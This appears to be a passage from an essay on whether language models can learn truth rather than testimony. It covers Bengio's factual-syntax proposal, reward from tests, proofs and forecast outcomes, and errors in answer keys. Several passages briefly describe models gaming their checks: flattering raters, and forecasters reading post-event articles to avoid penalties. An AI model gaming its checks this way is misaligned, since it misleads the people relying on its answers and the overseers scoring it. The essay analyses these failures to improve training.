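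The argument works best where there are measurements. Suppose all 100 statisticians relied on one misleading trial, and the readings from a later, larger trial are 1,000 times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it works. A network that treated "the drug works" as meaning that experts accept it would still give that sentence a high probability. It would give a low probability to "the drug lowers patients' blood pressure", because the readings measure blood pressure. But for a blood-pressure drug the two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so the probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalize the network.

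The meaning of "x is true" is much less constrained where nobody has measured anything. Informed people who accept a claim usually also accept its translations and obvious consequences, so a variable that tracks their agreement passes most tests of consistency. The argument about description length also doesn't rule out a mixed reading, in which "x is true" means that x is so where measurements exist and that informed people agree on x everywhere else. This reading is only slightly longer to state than the intended one, and it might fit the records just as well. This seems to me the most serious gap in the case for accuracy.

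Bengio acknowledged the problem when someone asked after his talk which part of the programme might turn out to be hard. He said the meaning of the hidden variables might drift, and that he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking that the variables mean what a normal language model would take them to mean. This check would catch a network that used "works" to mean "fails", but it might miss one that confused truth with expert agreement, because a normal language model could have the same confusion.

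The paper proposes several other tests:

- comparing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about somebody's making it;
- checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation;
- checking that the network respects entailments and contradictions;
- using factual syntax for kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as communication acts.

Current models would probably struggle with translation, given how much less accurate Srey and colleagues' scores were in Hindi than in English.

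The test that comes closest to addressing the difficulty asks about claims that rarely had factual records in training. But as with the truth probes, it would have to include claims that nearly all informed people got wrong.

### Who decides what counts as verified?

Somebody has to choose which statements get factual syntax, and that person seems to be another author. An audience member at Bengio's talk raised a similar worry, asking how the pipeline would establish what is true when so much of the data comes from the internet. Bengio answered that it mostly wouldn't. A sentence from a website would be recorded as something the website published, and factual syntax would be used only for data known to be true.

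The stakes are high because the posterior takes factual records as given. Once x is among them, the probability of x is 1, and no later evidence can lower it:

P(x | x, any other evidence consistent with it) = 1.

When x appears only in communication acts, its probability stays below 1 as long as the speakers might be mistaken, however many experts assert it. A proof or a measurement can then lower that probability. Labeling a false statement as fact is therefore far worse than recording it as an expert's claim. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rewriting may make rare errors, and they recommend making the network's answers more cautious and using quality checks to flag suspicious records.

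Very little should qualify as factual under the paper's definition, which admits measured values, outputs of computations and proven statements, but excludes even widespread opinions. Yet the paper's own example of a verified fact, that the Earth orbits the Sun, is a conclusion from centuries of observation, not an instrument reading. Wiblin went further, suggesting that early versions begin with statements that 99.9% of people would agree with, and Bengio's "exactly the plan" covered this too. Such a list consists of testimony. Nearly all of it would be correct, but the same rule applied to physicists in 1880 might well have admitted the aether, and a network trained on the result could never have concluded from the Michelson–Morley experiment that the aether did not exist.

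The objection is weaker against the strict definition. Whoever decides that monitor logs count as measurements doesn't decide what numbers the monitors recorded, and neither did the company that chose which logs to publish. Selection can still mislead, but the paper's formal model includes variables for which statements reached the dataset, so a network could in principle learn that a company publishes only its good results and correct for that. The paper also assumes that nobody chose the data to produce a particular effect, and it leaves such attacks out of scope.

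Under the strict definition, factual records will be scarce and unevenly spread. There are plenty for blood pressure and arithmetic. Bengio told Wiblin that for history, psychology, or what people actually want, there are usually only communication acts, and these often contradict each other. On moral questions, the paper treats "torture is wrong" as something that people have said, and offers no guarantee that the network would converge on the moral truth if there is one. In all these areas, the network's probability for "x is true" depends on what people have said about x and on what it has learned elsewhere about when people are right.

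## Training against measurements, proofs and outcomes

LawZero's design puts measurements into the corpus as a special kind of text. Developers can also use measurements to score what a model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program assigns it a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers normally do this after next-word training, so the model has already learned from an enormous amount of testimony by then.

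A reward can still favour the right answer when the training text does not. When half of the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus followed a false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c, next-word training left his models with no preference for the right answers. Suppose a program tests each answer with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 5, and gives it 1 if it matches the original expression and 0 if it doesn't. The original expression and the correct expansion, ab + ac, both equal 21, but ab + c equals 11. A model that uses each rule half the time scores 0.5 on average, and one that always uses the correct rule scores 1. Training on this reward therefore favours the correct rule, which training on more text of the same kind would not do.

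### Whose judgement each signal carries

| Signal | What earns a reward | Whose judgement it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | An answer that a rater likes | The rater's, about the facts and about what makes a good answer |
| Written answer key | An answer that matches the key | The key writer's, about the facts |
| Program test or proof checker | An answer that passes | The test writer's, about what should count as passing |
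| Later event | A high probability for what happened | That of whoever chose the question and ruled on the outcome |

Human ratings are the closest to ordinary testimony, because raters who believe the blood-pressure drug's brochure will reward answers that agree with it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* notes that approval is itself a fact, so a model can track it very accurately while being wrong about the subject of its answers, with flattery the clearest case. Ratings carry information about the drug only if the raters have some, for instance because they looked up the trial results.

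Grading against an answer key doesn't depend on the grader's taste, but someone still wrote the key. If the question is whether a drug works and the answer in the key is "yes", that answer is someone's statement, and a model that matches it earns the reward whether or not the drug works.

When a model is trained against tests, proof checkers or later events, people choose the question but not the answer. For example, someone might ask whether a trial due next year will find that the drug lowers blood pressure by at least five points. That person picks the threshold and someone else announces the result, but the patients' blood pressure determines which forecasts earn a reward, much as it determined the numbers in the monitor log.

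### Mistakes in answer keys

Answer keys for difficult questions contain many mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers to published physics benchmarks. Of 98 apparent errors on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, 86 were mistakes in the benchmark, 4 were mistakes in the grading, and only 8 were the model's. On another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, 26 were mistakes in the benchmark, 48 were mistakes in the grading, and none were the model's. These figures leave out every answer that matched the key, so they don't mean that most of the keys are wrong. But a developer who used these keys for training would reward a model for reproducing the mistakes in them.

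*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 research-level calculations with previously unpublished answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could run code and search the web, got 49 right. Its score was lower at first, but when the researchers asked the experts about the disputed problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these errors, Astra's answers to the disputed problems were all correct.

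On those problems, Astra's answer differed from the one the problem's author had given, so it wasn't what that author would have said. A defender of the argument could reply that Astra was imitating a more careful physicist. But if "an author" can be anyone who would have done the calculation correctly, then "what an author would say" just means the right answer.

The correction worked only where Astra and the expert disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as right. Astra also relied heavily on what authors had written, since many of the problems adapt published calculations. It solved 46 problems without web access, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

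Models can also make mistakes by relying on familiar text. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web access. Two other models took formulas for five dimensions from a paper and applied them to a four-dimensional problem. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that strong models sometimes substitute a familiar textbook result for the one requested.

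### A proof that no one had written

In the physics test, people had to redo their calculations to find out who was right. A proof checker can settle such a dispute by itself. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the permitted axioms.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that every space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if some reversible map between them is continuous in both directions, and they are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions. The function y = x³, for example, is continuous in both directions and smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero.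 Proving that a space is a counterexample therefore requires showing that no map between it and the sphere is smooth in both directions, not just that one particular map fails.

According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof shows that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The claim that there are infinitely many appears only in the accompanying papers.

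The lead paper uses a different method from the Lean proof, one that builds on earlier work by people. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognises in it a programme that he or she helped to develop as a research mathematician. Morrison jokes that "maybe it is nonsense!" because that version has no Lean proof yet.

Before December, anyone could have written that the conjecture was false, and a next-word model could have written so by chance, but nobody had written the proof. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who submits it or why, so a reader who accepts the result isn't relying on the model's testimony. The reader does rely on the people who wrote the definitions, because if they had defined "smooth" wrongly, the checker would have accepted a proof of a different statement.

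Checking one finished proof gives little evidence of how the model learned to produce it, since training a network on thousands of attempts is a different process. But a developer can use the same checker in training, where it would reject a false lemma from a popular textbook just as it would in a finished proof.

### Forecasts scored by events

Proofs are no help with elections or share prices, but these eventually turn out one way or the other. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the penalty (p − y)². If the event's actual chance is q, the average penalty is

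q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. In the example of LawZero's design, the evidence gave the drug a 6% chance of working, while a copywriter would have written that it works 69% of the time. If a later trial settles the matter, a model that answers 6% pays 0.06 on average and a model that answers 69% pays 0.45.

Log loss also rewards honest probabilities, so the important difference here is what the model predicts, not the form of the penalty. Next-word training elicits honest probabilities for which word comes next, rather than for what happens, as training on outcomes does.

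Results so far are good but uneven. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Its average penalty on new questions was 0.199, compared with 0.215 for the model it started from, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the betting crowd. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by 27% and put it ahead of a model seven times its size.

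A model might do well on past events because it has read about them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, ruled this out by starting from a model released in July 2025 and training it on later events. The model could search only articles available at each forecast date. After training, the outcome it rated most likely was correct for 50.5% of 230 further events from March to May 2026, up from 41.6%. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that runs higher because many questions had more than two possible outcomes.

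Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small open model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and report that it beat every leading model they tested. Its penalty was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, but answering 50% to every question would have beaten both. The questions were hard ones whose outcomes the market considered uncertain, but the bettors still scored 0.189. Training did reduce the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often events happened, from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

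Outcomes can also teach the wrong lesson if the training procedure handles them badly. In a popular method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's reward counts relative to the others. The standard version then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's answers scatter slightly around 20%. The rewards are four times as spread out when the event happens as when it doesn't, because changing p slightly changes the penalty at a rate of 2 × 0.8 in the first case and 2 × 0.2 in the second. Dividing by the spread therefore gives too little weight to the times it happens, and by Ye and colleagues' formula, training aims for

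(0.2 / 1.6) / (0.2 / 1.6 + 0.8 / 0.4) = 0.06.

A model that had correctly settled on 20% would drift towards 6%. Ye and colleagues left out the division. When they put it back, the probabilities got worse, although the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often.

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered different questions from the AI systems, in 2024, so the comparison is partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness.

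A direct contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually finished ahead of every bot.

These contests don't show how much training on outcomes contributed. The leading system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, and those two steps alone might explain much of its success.

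### Inherited corrections and live ones

Once training ends, new events no longer change the network's settings. Brett Reynolds bases a distinction on this in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces or what people accept from it. He uses "system" to mean the model and any records, tools, sensors and reviewers in use at the time.

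Derivative answerability comes from corrections that people made before the model learned from their texts. If doctors once overestimated a drug, measured its effects and rewrote their textbooks, a model trained on the new textbooks learns the corrected estimate. Live answerability requires that a new discrepancy can change the output now. If a patient's blood pressure rises this afternoon, a model with no access to the monitor will answer as it did this morning.

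A model can inherit accuracy from its training texts only if somebody corrected those texts against the facts and the effect of the corrections survives training. Propaganda can leave equally lasting patterns in a model, but its writers revised it to suit an audience or a party.

For Reynolds, rewards from tests and proof checkers can strengthen derivative answerability, because they correct a model against an independent standard, but they don't make it live. A model that has learned arithmetic from a checker still can't tell whether today's figure is right. The forecasting agents are live in one respect, since they can search for news before they answer. *FutureWorld* (2026) extends this to training by giving the model a stream of open questions and rewarding it as events resolve, although each correction can come only after its event.

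A system with ongoing access to the facts can still fail to correct its errors. It must also detect the discrepancy, have a check that doesn't repeat the original error, get enough information to identify what to change, and then change it. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift, but whose alerts everyone ignores.

He predicts that each aid will help mainly with the tasks that need what it supplies.

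| Aid | Should help most with | Should help less with |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers and keeping the commonest | Consistency | Facts that the model has no access to |
| Training on human preferences | Conversational manner | Accuracy, unless raters check the facts |
| Searching records | Recent or documented facts | Questions that need a new measurement |
| Running code | Calculations, and programs with informative tests | Whatever the tests leave out |
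| Image input | Recognising objects | Calibrated measurement |

To test this, Reynolds proposes giving a model a search tool and a measuring tool, then asking it some medical questions that guidelines can answer and others that require a current reading from the patient. If searching helped equally with both, that would count against his argument. A second test compares a checker derived from the same model with one that other people trained separately. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and both checkers are right 90% of the time. If the related checker repeats 80 of the model's mistakes, it catches 20. A checker that errs independently repeats about 10 and catches 90. But it also wrongly flags about 90 correct answers, compared with 20 for the related checker, so Reynolds counts false alarms too.

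Nobody has yet run these tests on real systems. Reynolds has tried his method of analysis only on simulated data, which he says can't establish the claim. Some other results loosely fit his predictions. Web access made little difference to the physics calculations, where the agents could run code with or without it. By contrast, Afifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which outcome training improved a forecasting model's score by 7 points when it had research to read and by 3 when it didn't. But these were different models on different tasks. Reynolds also concedes that a simpler theory, that models do better with more relevant information, predicts that searching will help most where the answer is on record.

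### What checkers miss

Most questions have no proof checker or test. Chandra and colleagues point out that even in theoretical physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the process, after someone has found a theory and a question worth asking. The best reply is that events can check answers to many more questions than proofs can, and Turtel and colleagues note that outcomes become known over time without anyone having to label them. A model could also forecast what an excavation will find, which would extend the method to some questions about the past, but the method can't be used for questions on which no new evidence will ever appear.

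Someone also has to choose the test. If the program that checked Krestnikov's rule had tried only a = 1, a(b + c) and ab + c would both have equaled b + c, and the false rule would have passed every time. Bettors' interests influence which forecasts get checked. Afifi and colleagues used only questions with at least $5,000 in bets, and 74% of their training questions were about politics, cryptocurrency or finance. Still, a bad test is easier to fix than an author's bias. Anyone can add a case with a = 2, and the false rule then fails, whatever the original test's writer believed.

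A model may also learn to satisfy the checker without getting the facts right. A forecasting agent that found an article published after the event could answer 100% without being penalised, so Afifi and colleagues filtered its search results in three stages. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalises it. Some checkers are very hard to game, however. A correctly stated theorem with an accepted proof is true, and over many events no forecaster can expect to beat honest probabilities without finding out the results early. But these checkers test only the answer, so the explanation that comes with it may still be wrong.

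The least clear question is how far success in areas where answers can be checked carries over to other areas. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but leaves open how well it does on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Bettors can't settle most conditional questions, because only one of the possible conditions will occur.

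There is some evidence that gains carry over between similar tasks. Ye and colleagues' model also improved on a second forecasting benchmark, from 51.3% to 57.9%. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags, a network learned which source agreed with known answers and then relied on it more for new claims. This gives a more general reason for hope, because checked facts could likewise teach a model which authors to believe on subjects that nobody can check. This would fail with an author who is careful about claims readers can verify and careless or dishonest about the rest.
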